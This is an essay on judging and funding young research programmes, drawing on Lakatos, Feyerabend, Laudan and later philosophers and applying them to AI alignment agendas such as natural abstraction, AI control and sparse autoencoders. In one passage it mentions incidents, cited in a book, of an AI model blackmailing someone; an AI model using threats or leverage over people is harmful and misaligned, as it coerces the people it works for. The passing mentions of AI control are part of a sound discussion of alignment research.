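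The LessWrong essay *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recommends asking both whether an approach makes progress on its own terms and whether it is likely to lead to better approaches. By the second test, an agenda could be worth pursuing even if its central idea is wrong. The essay's author had asked Wentworth whether "natural abstraction", Wentworth's own agenda, was a good paradigm for alignment. The agenda is based on the hypothesis that very different minds will form many of the same high-level concepts. Wentworth said it was not a good paradigm but might lead to a better one, and guessed that the right paradigm was "maybe 3" away. The author contrasts this with AI control, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Control seems tractable now, but Wentworth, as the author remembers the argument, doubted that it would lead to anything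 deeper. The author admits that people may not be able to predict accurately which approaches will lead to better ones. Researchers who expect to be wrong three times can also accept a lot of evidence against their current idea without abandoning the agenda.

### How reviewers and readers treat novel work

Wentworth's argument rests on invented characters. Two large studies give evidence about how science actually treats unfamiliar work.

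Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real competition for medical research grants. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who each read 15 without knowing who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, the pattern cannot be explained by friendly reviewers choosing familiar topics. But the experiment does not show that the low scores were mistaken, since highly novel projects may be more likely to fail.

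In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) checked whether each research article published in 2001 and indexed in the Web of Science cited a combination of journals that no earlier article had cited together. Only about 11% did. The most novel articles were more likely than ordinary ones to be among the top 1% most cited over the following 15 years, but less likely to be among the top 1% over the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected, and their citation counts varied more. A funder who judges by early citations will therefore undervalue some of the best work.

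Together the studies provide good evidence that ordinary review is too hard on novelty, at least in the established sciences. They provide less evidence about vague ideas, because every article in the second study had already passed peer review, and a paper that cites an unusual combination of journals can still make a precise claim. Wang and colleagues also found that novel work is riskier, so a funder who wants the rare successes has to accept more failures.

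### The exchange between Shimi and Ngo

A few weeks after Shimi's essay, Richard Ngo's *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022) proposed a test that would reject many young ideas. Ngo wrote that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight in a compelling way. Even listeners who don't believe the insight should readily agree that it is the type of idea that would be a big insight if it were true, such as Einstein's claim that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. Ngo himself offered some counterexamples. For example, even after Alan Turing had explained his abstract computing machines, a reasonable listener might have wondered whether they were anything more than a complicated mess.

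Ngo then listed eight candidate insights, seven of them from proposals for alignment. One was Stuart Russell's claim that an AI system that is uncertain about human preferences will let people correct it. Ngo thought none of the eight was powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. He believed that optimisation towards general intelligence also pushes towards misalignment by default. If so, someone who explores without a powerful insight is more likely to arrive at a proposal whose flaw they can no longer see than to find an exception to this tendency. Ngo therefore asked people who propose an alignment technique to say which part of it would solve the hard version of the problem, or to admit that it would help only if alignment is fairly easy.

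Shimi replied that the test was too strict. He predicted that almost any great solution, if traced back far enough, would include a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea. He accused Ngo of a double standard, since Ngo had considered Darwin and Einstein after their theories matured but Turing before he had proved anything. Some insights also change the rules by which people judge them. On Feyerabend's reading, Galileo had to redefine rest and movement before a moving Earth made sense, and this could look like cheating to his contemporaries.

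Ngo denied the double standard, because Darwin's insight had needed decades of further work, but said he too was "a fan of productive mistakes." He mainly wanted people to distinguish "I have an insight that could plausibly solve alignment" from "I have very little traction, but this is the best direction I've got." He would be happy if all his post did was lead people to say they had meant the second. Newcomers often idealize established researchers, he said, and a plain statement of an idea's status would save them a lot of time. Shimi agreed.

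Shimi and Ngo never settled the historical question. Shimi called his view an empirical prediction and asked for counterexamples, but nobody in the discussion checked it against a set of discoveries. Another participant suggested applying Ngo's test to claimed breakthroughs but not to the choice of what to work on, which would leave both men mostly right. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejected a premise they shared. He argued that alignment is engineering, and that engineers reached space by improving and combining many components, so it would be a mistake to ask which one solved the hard problem.

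### Shelter without an end date

The main objection to these arguments for patience is that they apply equally to every idea. Any theory might improve, any experiment might be faulty, and any mistake might turn out to be productive. A critic on LessWrong complained that alignment theorists use words such as "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect their work from refutation. Feyerabend asked why a scientist whom Lakatos allows to wait should not "wait a little longer", but the same question applies to Feyerabend's own defence of tenacity.

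Feyerabend could answer that scientists shelter a theory only until a rival does better, however long that takes. This worked in physics because Einstein and his opponents both cared how particles move in a fluid. In alignment, supporters of different agendas often disagree about which problem they are trying to solve, so one agenda's success need not count against another.

Another reply is to limit what the shelter provides. The butterfly rule takes a few hours of a friend's time and doesn't require anyone to fund the idea or believe it, so an end date hardly matters. The case for patience weakens as the idea requires more time, money or trust, and it is weakest when developers would have to rely on the idea to keep a system safe.

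Defenders can also argue that untested ideas can still be criticized without experiments. One person can propose an alignment scheme while another tries to break it, and the two can then look for other schemes that the same flaw would defeat. Researchers can also look for a proof that no scheme of a certain kind could work. A commenter on Shimi's essay gave the example of Kurt Gödel, who showed that mathematicians could not have the complete and consistent system they were hoping for. Both kinds of criticism require an idea definite enough to argue about.

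These replies justify a period of shelter, but a funder can't use them to decide how long it should last. A group could describe its status as honestly as Ngo wished, welcome every critic, and still learn nothing about alignment in ten years.

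## Lakatos's method of judging a research programme by its record

The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) wanted scientists to be able to give an idea time and still say when it was failing. He taught at the London School of Economics, where Popper was a senior colleague and Feyerabend became a close friend. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) agreed with Kuhn that scientists often keep a theory after experiments seem to have refuted it, but he thought Kuhn had reduced their reasons to mob psychology. He proposed judging the whole series of theories that a group produces as it deals with its difficulties, rather than judging each theory separately.

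### The core, the belt and the two heuristics

Lakatos called such a series a research programme. Its theories share a hard core, the central claims that the programme's members agree not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To work out where Mars will be tonight, an astronomer needs the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies in the solar system as well as these four laws, and assumptions about how light passes through the atmosphere and the telescope. These auxiliary hypotheses make up the protective belt.

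A programme's core, C, and its belt, B₁, together imply an observation, O. If O does not appear, either C or B₁ may be at fault, as Duhem argued. Lakatos added a rule, the negative heuristic, that the programme's members do not blame C. They replace B₁ with a new belt, B₂, and test C and B₂ together. The core may be testable, but it is irrefutable within the programme because the members have decided to treat it that way.

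Popper would have objected to such a decision, but if scientists dropped every theory that conflicted with a known fact, they would have none left. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, pointed out that when Newton published the *Principia*, it was common knowledge that his theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) adds the case of Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift against the farther ones over the year. Astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus's book, and by then they had long accepted that the Earth moves.

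The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. His third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first without forces between them. Next he replaced the points with solid balls. According to Lakatos, the mathematical difficulties this caused delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Later models had spinning balls, planets that pulled on one another, and planets that bulged.

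Newton made most of the early changes to his models for theoretical reasons, without waiting for observations to contradict them. He knew that his first models were false and roughly what would replace them. A programme with a plan like this can ignore many anomalies for a while and still have useful work to do.

The two heuristics are useful for judging an agenda that is too young to have results. Suppose a group's core claim is that neural networks store concepts as separate features, and its protective belt includes the assumption that a sparse autoencoder of a certain size will find them. If the autoencoder fails, anyone can follow the negative heuristic by blaming the autoencoder instead of the core claim. It is harder to say in advance which simplifications the present autoencoders make, in what order researchers will remove them, and why. A group that can do this has a positive heuristic,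 and a funder can ask to see it in the first year.

### Theoretical and empirical progress

Suppose a programme has produced the theories T₁ = (C and B₁), T₂ = (C and B₂), and so on. It is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts something novel that the previous one did not, and empirically progressive if some of these novel predictions come true. A programme that is both is progressive, and any other is degenerating. Lakatos required every revision to make a novel prediction but required these predictions to come true only "intermittently", so several revisions in a row might have their predictions fail before one succeeded.

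The first requirement resembles Popper's rule for new auxiliary hypotheses, but Popper and Lakatos disagree about what to do when the new prediction fails. Suppose the supporters of features blame the autoencoder's size, but an autoencoder ten times larger still does worse than the linear probe. Popper would tell them to give up the theory, while Lakatos would let them revise the belt again as long as the next revision also predicted something new. The failure would stay on the programme's record.

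One of Lakatos's favourite examples of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory and observations of a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when the comet would return. It came back on time, after Halley's death. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Marxists had made bold predictions, such as that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When these failed, Marxists explained each failure afterwards and predicted nothing new that came true. Lakatos had been a committed Stalinist before he turned against Marxism, so he was not a detached judge, but the example shows what he meant by degeneration.

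### Neptune and Vulcan

In his lectures, Lakatos used to describe an imaginary planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it, calculates where that planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. When nothing appears, the astronomer blames a cloud of cosmic dust and sends a satellite to detect it. If the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer suspects the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Each step adds a testable claim, and Lakatos considered the programme progressive as long as some of these claims proved right.

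Astronomers made the first of these moves twice in the nineteenth century. By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted noticeably from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, added an unknown planet to the protective belt, and calculated where it should be. John Couch Adams made a similar calculation in England. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune within about one degree of Le Verrier's position. No rival theory had given anyone a reason to look there, so the prediction was novel as well as true, and the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit became evidence for Newton's laws.

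Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory either. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly shifts around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that it was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and suggested that one or more unseen bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, often during eclipses, but never found it.

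By Lakatos's criteria, Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were equally good when he made them. Both kept the Newtonian core, and both predicted where astronomers would find a new planet. If anything, his success with Neptune was a reason to look for Vulcan. The method therefore could not have warned anyone that Vulcan did not exist. It could only help astronomers judge their response once the searches had failed. Lakatos would have called it degeneration to suppose that Vulcan was too small and faint for any telescope, because this would have protected the hypothesis by removing its prediction.

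Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory despite Mercury's anomalous orbit until Einstein offered a better one. But not all of them protected the core as he described. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the law of gravitation by raising the power of distance very slightly above 2. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, cites the philosopher Alan Musgrave's argument that Newtonians did not all declare the core irrefutable. Allan suggests they kept the inverse-square law because it made sense to them. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so anything that spreads out evenly from a point, as light does, weakens in that proportion. This explanation would not work for a slightly different power.

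Allan also complains that critics can identify a programme's core only in hindsight, as Lakatos admitted, and have no clear rules for doing so. This is a serious problem for judging a young agenda, because after a prediction fails, its members can decide that the failed claim was never part of the core. An outsider can't prove otherwise unless the members wrote the core down beforehand.

### Two definitions of a novel prediction

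At first, Lakatos counted a fact as novel for a programme only if no rival predicted it and nobody already knew it. Mercury was a problem for this definition. According to Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1993), Mercury's perihelion appears to move 5,026 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century because the reference system in which astronomers measure it moves, and another 531 because of disturbances within the solar system. Classical mechanics left a further 43 unexplained.

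In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. Physicists generally regarded this as a great success. But astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so by Lakatos's definition it was not a novel fact and earned Einstein's programme no credit.

Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a change, which Lakatos accepted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a fact is novel for a programme if

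- none of the programme's rivals predicts it, and
- either it is not yet known, or it is known but the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it.

Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems, so Mercury's orbit now counted in its favour under Zahar's definition. The definition also matches the ordinary suspicion of theories that someone has adjusted to fit the data. But to apply it, a critic has to know how the theory came about. Einstein knew of Mercury's anomaly while he was working, and in 1913 he used it to check an earlier version of the theory, which gave the wrong figure. Most historians would still say he did not build the final version around Mercury, but they need his letters and manuscripts to support this. Feyerabend objects that relativity alone does not yield the result, because the calculation also relies on classical physics. In Lakatos's terms,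 the success therefore belongs to the core and the belt together.

The change affects the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares cite incidents that were already known when the book came out, so under Lakatos's first definition the incidents could not support its theory as novel facts. They could under Zahar's definition, because Yudkowsky had been warning about badly motivated AI long before any model blackmailed anyone. But if the rival theory that Barnett and colleagues propose would also have led people to expect the incidents, they are not novel under either definition.

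### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's best case for patience comes from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout, an English physician, anonymously published the claim that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. He knew that many measured weights did not fit. Chlorine's, for example, was about 35.5. Prout attributed the mismatches to impure samples, which his followers set out to purify.

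Lakatos pointed out that a measured atomic weight of 35.5 for chlorine contradicts Prout only if the chlorine is pure. To say that it is pure, a chemist has to assume that applying all the known purifying procedures, of which Lakatos imagined seventeen, leaves a single pure element. The experiment shows that this assumption and Prout's claim cannot both be true, but not which one is false. The theory of purification was no more certain than Prout's.

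Chemists disagreed about what to conclude. In 1860 Jean Stas, after very careful measurements, declared Prout's idea unfounded. Jean de Marignac replied at once that Stas's experiments were excellent but that imperfect methods might still explain the differences. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas, arguing in 1871 that hydrogen could not have heavier and lighter molecules because someone would have separated them. In 1886 William Crookes correctly suggested that some atomic weights were only averages, but the theories he then proposed about how to separate the components were wrong.

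The faulty assumption was that chemical methods can always separate two different elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school, and Frederick Soddy in particular, found that atoms can differ in weight but behave identically in chemical reactions. We now call such atoms isotopes. Ordinary chlorine is roughly three parts of an isotope of weight about 35 to one part of an isotope of weight about 37, so its average weight is near 35.5. Harold Urey's group found heavy hydrogen in 1931.

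Lakatos concluded that there had never been any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He considered it worthwhile even before the discovery of isotopes, because its supporters kept exposing faults in purification methods. Prout had made a similar point in 1815, when he wrote that an investigation might reveal new facts even if his conclusions proved wrong.

I find this only half convincing. Prout's core turned out to be close to the truth, although isotopes' weights are not exact whole numbers and atoms are not made of hydrogen, so forbidding chemists to think about it would have been a mistake. But the answer came from research on radioactivity, pursued for other reasons, and Lakatos complained that Prout's followers lacked the imagination to try separating elements by physical means such as powerful centrifuges. Another fifty years of funding for chemical purification might not have found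 isotopes. The case shows that a rejected idea can deserve to survive, but it is much weaker evidence that its supporters deserved more money.

### Leniency towards young programmes

Lakatos wrote that "one must treat budding programmes leniently." He thought criticism must not end a programme as quickly as Popper had imagined, and he blamed strict falsificationism for slowing science, for instance by encouraging nineteenth-century opposition to the theory of atoms. Bohr would have delayed publishing his model of the atom if Rutherford had not encouraged him to publish a first version that was obviously false.

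Leniency is warranted partly because young programmes seldom compete directly. Newton's theory of light first dealt with how light bends when it enters glass or water, while the rival wave theory first dealt with interference. They began to contradict each other about the same phenomena only as both grew. Even then, one defeat did not settle the matter. In 1802 Thomas Young claimed that an experiment in which light passes through two slits had decided the question in favour of waves. Other physicists agreed only much later, after Augustin-Jean Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and Newton's followers could not match its progress. Lakatos allowed a defeated programme to come back if it produced a new version with more content than the last and some of the new content proved correct.

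Lakatos was just as lenient about cores that nobody could test. The followers of Descartes believed that everything in nature works like clockwork, by one thing pushing another. No observation can contradict this, because a hidden mechanism is always possible. Lakatos thought it reasonable to keep such an idea as long as it led people to theories with successful new predictions. The Cartesians eventually stopped producing such theories. When Newton's gravity seemed to act across empty space, they redescribed it as the effect of unseen pushes, and Lakatos dismissed most of this work as a linguistic exercise. Researchers pursuing an alignment agenda can likewise end up spending their time translating other people's results into their own vocabulary.

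Lakatos is unclear about what should happen when a failing programme has no rival. In 1968 he wrote that scientists should not eliminate a theory without accepting a better one. This would protect an agenda simply because nobody else was working on its problem. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may not have held this view without exception, since he seems to have thought people could reasonably give up Marxism even if no other theory predicted the fate of capitalism. Allowing people to give up a failing programme without a replacement is more sensible, because in a field as small and divided as alignment, the lack of a rival may only mean that few people have tried to develop one.

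### Programmes that make no empirical predictions

None of this helps us judge a programme that consists of definitions and proofs. Lakatos developed a separate criterion for such work in a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to build an inductive logic, a formal system for calculating how strongly a body of evidence supports a scientific theory. This logic was never meant to predict new facts, so nobody could fairly criticise it for failing to do so.

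The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Lakatos thought had gone wrong with Carnap's programme. People within the programme began by asking how facts can support real scientific theories. To answer that, Carnap had to solve several smaller problems, some of which raised further problems, which raised others in turn. The programme seemed busy and successful to the people within it because they kept solving some of these problems, but they ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

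Lakatos counted it as progress when a group solved a more interesting problem than the one it began with. A programme degenerates when its new problems are less interesting than the old one. In extreme cases, its members solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created" while working on the original problem.

A critic who uses this criterion has to decide what is interesting, and Lakatos was not neutral. He devised it while trying to overturn most philosophers' view that Carnap had won a long debate with Popper. Because he built the criterion to fit Carnap's case, that case cannot count in its favour by Zahar's standard. The criterion also needs an addition, because artificial problems are often a proper first step. Newton's point-like planets were no more realistic than Carnap's urns, but Newton could explain how he would get from a point to a real planet, and then did so.

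A critic can therefore ask what each solved problem in a mathematical agenda, such as agent foundations, contributes to the original problem. The agenda's researchers should be able to answer in terms that outsiders understand. They could also show, as Kwa recommends, that outsiders wanted the problem solved, which would be good evidence that the researchers hadn't invented it for themselves.

### Feyerabend's objection that one can always wait longer

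Lakatos's criteria show whether a programme has done well so far, but Feyerabend objected that they never give anyone a reason to stop working on one. They argued about this for years, and Lakatos died in 1974 before he wrote the full reply he had promised. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini reconstructs the argument as an imaginary dialogue that paraphrases their letters and publications.

Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's criteria can guide what scientists do only if there is a time limit after which it is irrational to continue with a degenerating programme. Without a limit, scientists can do as they please. But Lakatos had defended young theories because they might improve, and a degenerating programme might also recover. Any time limit would therefore rule out some programmes that were about to recover, which was the mistake Lakatos had found in Popper.

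Lakatos replied that he was judging programmes, not giving advice. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but must not hide or belittle the programme's poor record. Feyerabend compared this to letting a thief steal as much as he likes and praising him as honest because he admits it.

Lakatos also thought outsiders could refuse to support such a programme. In his view, editors should reject papers that merely restate its position or explain away contrary evidence, and foundations should refuse to fund it. Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set liberal standards and then relied on conservative institutions to enforce them strictly.

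I think this answer is better than Feyerabend allowed. A researcher who persists at their own expense risks little more than their own time, while a foundation has to choose among many applicants and can turn one down without calling its idea false. But Lakatos also had to assume that a programme's past is some guide to its future. In Motterlini's dialogue he accepts this assumption and suggests that a scientific community should give most of its resources, though not all, to the programme that has been progressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, finds no developed answer to the dilemma in his surviving letters to Feyerabend and regards the problem as open. Judging by past record can go wrong, as it did when a verdict on IQ research that Lakatos had encouraged was overturned within thirteen years.

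A simple calculation shows what can be saved. Suppose a sound programme has a probability p of confirming a novel prediction in any given year, and an empty programme has none. A sound programme will then go n years without a success with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and an empty one is certain to. If we begin by thinking the programme equally likely to be sound or empty, then after n years without a success

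P(sound) = (1 − p)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ).

Ten such years reduce the probability from 50% to about 10% if p = 0.2, but only to about 45% if p = 0.02. Feyerabend is right that no particular year is decisive, but each year of waiting makes the programme somewhat less credible, by an amount that depends on how soon a sound programme should have produced something. The programme's members should estimate p at the start, because after a disappointing decade they will be tempted to say it was always tiny.

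### Branahl's stagnant programmes

The calculation fails when nobody can carry out the tests. p is then zero for sound and empty programmes alike, so a lack of successes doesn't show which kind a programme is. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that Lakatos's two categories don't cover this situation, and adds a third, the stagnant programme, which is neither progressive nor degenerating because outside limits prevent anyone from judging it. A programme must meet all four of Branahl's criteria to count as stagnant.

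1. **Pure theorizing.** The programme has gone so long without empirical success that its own researchers see this as a problem and no longer think it reasonable to call the programme progressive.
2. **Singularity.** No rival programme is making progress on the same questions. Several stagnant programmes can exist side by side if the same obstacle holds them all up.
3. **Benign epistemic limits.** The obstacle is outside the researchers' control, such as a lack of technology or money, or the limits of human intelligence. Wrong predictions, bad methods and badly posed problems do not qualify, and nor does a programme that has simply finished its work.
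4. **Scientific value.** The programme's questions are too important to abandon. Signs of this include continued funding, public support and a new generation of active researchers.

Branahl's examples come from fundamental physics, including string theory. Some proposed particles would appear only at energies as high as about 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts. Present colliders reach roughly 10⁴, and a planned successor might reach 10⁵ in some forty years. Physicists might already have the correct theory but no direct way to find out. Still, experiments have already ruled out many versions of supersymmetry, a family of theories that predicts a partner for each known particle, and Branahl accepts that some of this work is degenerating.

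The category corrects the mistake of calling a programme degenerating because it has no confirmed predictions, which blames the theorists for the lack of a machine to test them. But it doesn't answer Feyerabend's objection. Branahl declines to set a time limit and admits that the objection would defeat any limit one chose. The first criterion leaves each discipline to judge how long is too long.

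Failing programmes could also easily meet some of the criteria. Funding and a supply of young researchers show that a programme is popular, and a funder who takes them as signs of value may be relying on the decisions of earlier funders. In alignment, where groups define the problem differently, supporters of almost any agenda can claim that it has no rival. Branahl is also inconsistent about what "stagnant" means. A stagnant programme is supposed to be impossible to evaluate, yet Branahl says that meeting the criteria confirms that its methods are sound and promising. The consequences for funding are also unclear. Branahl suggests that stagnation can justify extra support, but also that governments might "watch and wait" before they spend billions on a collider.

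The judgement therefore depends mostly on the third criterion. This criterion can be demanding if it requires the programme's members to name the obstacle, say what they would expect to observe without it, and explain why no weaker test is possible today. The physicists can do the first two, because they can state the energy at which a particle should appear. An alignment researcher with a precise claim about systems more capable than any that exist may be able to do the same, though the claim stops being stagnant once such a system can be tested. An agenda whose central terms are still undefined does not qualify, because its members could not say what to measure even if they had a better instrument.

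## Working on an idea without believing it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan thought scientists could have good reason to work on a new idea even though it has no track record. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he distinguished accepting a theory (treating it "as if it were true") from pursuing it (working on it). Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, explains why Laudan needed the distinction. A new theory usually starts with less support than the established one, so if scientists worked only on theories they accepted, no new theory could gain enough support to compete.

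### Pursuit and acceptance

In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) borrow a description of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Someone who pursues a hypothesis states it as precisely as possible, relates it to other hypotheses, applies it to new areas, works out its consequences and tests them. None of this requires believing the hypothesis, or even thinking it probable. Physicists study the Ising model, for example, although they know it is a drastically simplified picture of a magnet.

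People accept a theory when they act in ways that would be unsafe or foolish if it were false. One of Fischer's examples is a researcher deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a trial volunteer. Similarly, a developer who releases a model because a detector found no harmful intent in its internal activity has accepted the theory behind the detector. A team that spends two years trying to improve the detector has only pursued the theory, and its members may think the theory is probably wrong.

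The distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it settles part of the dispute between people who want early tests and people who want to protect new ideas. It is reasonable to require an idea to pass Mayo's severe tests before relying on it, and some researchers can reasonably follow Feyerabend's principle of tenacity when choosing what to work on. A field can do both, because testing is part of pursuit, and an idea that fails a test may still be worth working on. Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, for example, was about pursuit, not acceptance.

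Pursuing an idea requires less evidence than accepting it, but the two sides can still disagree about funding, because money granted to one agenda can't go to another. People can also slide from pursuing an idea into accepting it. Duerr and Fischer complain that Kuhn never clearly separated the two, so it is hard to tell whether scientists who take up a new paradigm on "faith" believe it or are only working on it. An agenda with fifty researchers and a long list of papers can look like an established result to a developer who needs a safety method. Richard Ngo asks people to admit when they have "very little traction", which is a useful precaution against this.

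In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer also distinguish deciding to work on a theory yourself from judging that it is worth someone's effort. A researcher has time for one or two agendas but can consistently think that a dozen are worth pursuing. Adam Shimi took roughly this attitude when he credited several alignment agendas with progress but would not bet on any of them. So a referee may have good reason to recommend a grant for a project they would never join.

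### Four accounts of promise

If researchers don't have to believe an idea to work on it, they need another way to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but that it is always rational to pursue the one that is solving them fastest. Suppose an established theory has solved 200 problems in a century but only one in the past five years, while a new theory has solved eight in those five years. On his view, scientists should keep accepting the old theory, but any of them may reasonably work on the new one.

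Duerr and Fischer object that progress can be slow because few people are working on an idea. After a productive first decade, general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, then revived. Under a rule that required fast progress, physicists would not have worked on it during those three decades. Laudan's own rule survives this objection because it treats fast progress as a sufficient reason for pursuit, not a necessary one. But treating it as sufficient can also mislead, because researchers can progress faster by choosing easy problems, as Wentworth's imaginary Bob did with his toy results, or by inventing problems, as Lakatos accused Carnap's followers of doing. Von Eckardt (1990) also criticised the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, paying particular attention to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

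Laurie Anne Whitt's criteria, which the blog post *What Should We Do in Science?* lists among seven proposals, are that an idea deserves pursuit if it is empirically fertile and conceptually viable. Roughly, it must suggest new things to investigate, and its concepts must be sound enough to work with. It does not need a record of solved problems. Whitt looked for analogies that direct scientists to particular problems, and for experimental strategies to attack those problems. The idea that neural networks store concepts as features does well by these criteria, since it has analogies in neuroscience and researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features. But Fischer points out that Whitt left implicit what makes an experimental strategy a good one. That was the main difficulty with autoencoders, which gave researchers plenty to do but missed most of the known features in an artificial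 test.

Šešelja and Straßer proposed in 2014 that scientists judge a young theory by how coherent it could become. The criteria include potential consistency, potential explanatory power and potential "inferential density", meaning how closely inference could link the theory's claims. The theory must also be programmatic, so that researchers can see how to continue despite present anomalies, much as with Lakatos's positive heuristic. Šešelja and Straßer want to keep such theories alive because any accepted theory may run into a crisis, and scientists will then need an alternative. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, notes that work on these alternatives would be wasted if no crisis came, though even an unlikely crisis may be serious enough to prepare for.

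A vague idea can easily meet most of these requirements because they include the word "potential". Nobody can show that an undefined concept will never become consistent or explain anything. Reviewers will probably learn more by asking for the programme of work, because they can check whether there is one.

Duerr and Fischer also include in the comparison the resources needed to pursue each idea. They follow the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses are plentiful and that checking each one takes time, energy and money. They count as benefits the virtues an idea can be expected to have once developed, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena, as well as by-products, such as a better measuring technique, that researchers may gain even if the idea fails. The main resource is mental effort, and an idea requires less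 of it if it is simple, fits existing knowledge, resembles problems that researchers can already solve, or comes with a plan for its development.

The evaluator ranks these virtues, compares the ranking with scientific achievements they admire and with their general views about science, and adjusts all three until they agree. There is no formula for adding up the virtues, and competent evaluators may reach different conclusions. Duerr and Fischer accept this, partly because disagreement encourages a field to explore several ideas at once.

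Their account is the most useful of the four to a funder, who always has to consider costs. It also explains the appeal of a project that will be informative however it turns out. Physicists expected to learn a great deal at the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out, and an alignment group can look for similar experiments. The risk is that if familiarity counts as a saving, an unprecedented idea will look expensive. The grant reviewers whom Boudreau and colleagues studied already gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

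### Shaw's challenge

The philosopher Jamie Shaw has drawn on Feyerabend to question whether any such criteria can work. As Virmajoki explains the argument, an evaluator has to judge a new idea by its relation to current theories, methods and open problems, but the most valuable ideas may overturn them. Galileo's work conflicted with much of what educated people of his time believed, so a requirement to fit existing knowledge would have counted against it. The proper standard would be what scientists know after doing the research, so they could tell only in retrospect that an idea was worth pursuing.

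Virmajoki replies that judging a project does not require predicting its result. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but physicists can estimate whether an experiment is good enough for them to find out. This is a fair answer for ideas precise enough to suggest an experiment, but it helps less when researchers cannot yet say what they would measure.

Shaw's own answer is to limit when people use the criteria. *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction* (Shaw, 2022) contrasts two forecasts. In an example from Michael Polanyi, the discharge lamps that lit roads in the 1930s depended on atomic theory developed between 1900 and 1912. No planner in 1900 could have foreseen the theory, the lamps, or the popularity of the cars that made them necessary. But people can reasonably judge whether a cost-effective battery for commercial planes is possible within five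 years, because the technology is fairly advanced, the materials are abundant, and the market is unlikely to change drastically.

Shaw conjectures that forecasts of success are generally more reliable over short periods and reports, based on a rough survey of studies, that scientists' ability to predict research falls dramatically after about five years. The drop may come sooner in AI because the field changes so quickly.

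An urgent need for an answer doesn't make success easier to predict. Shaw imagines a president who demands, by next Saturday, a bomb that harms only foreign spies. Shaw counts research as urgent only if it is morally pressing, it is feasible with the people and equipment available, and scientists can predict that it will produce the knowledge in time. Alignment research may well be morally pressing without being predictable in this way.

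A funder who accepts Shaw's answer should use the criteria of promise to judge an agenda's prospects over the next year or two, rather than try to forecast where it will be in ten years. This is a reason to fund research in stages, as some funders do.

### What a first test is worth

Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of being good. A good idea is worth 100, in whatever units the funder uses, and a bad one is worth nothing. Developing either costs 3. If the funder develops the idea at once, the expected value is

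0.02 × 100 − 3 = −1.

A funder who wants good results on average should decline to fund such ideas, even though one in fifty would return more than thirty times its cost.

Now suppose there is a first test that costs 0.3. Every good idea passes, and so do 20% of bad ones. The chance that an idea passes is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216. If the funder develops only ideas that pass, the expected value is

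−0.3 + 0.02 × 100 − 0.216 × 3 ≈ +1.05.

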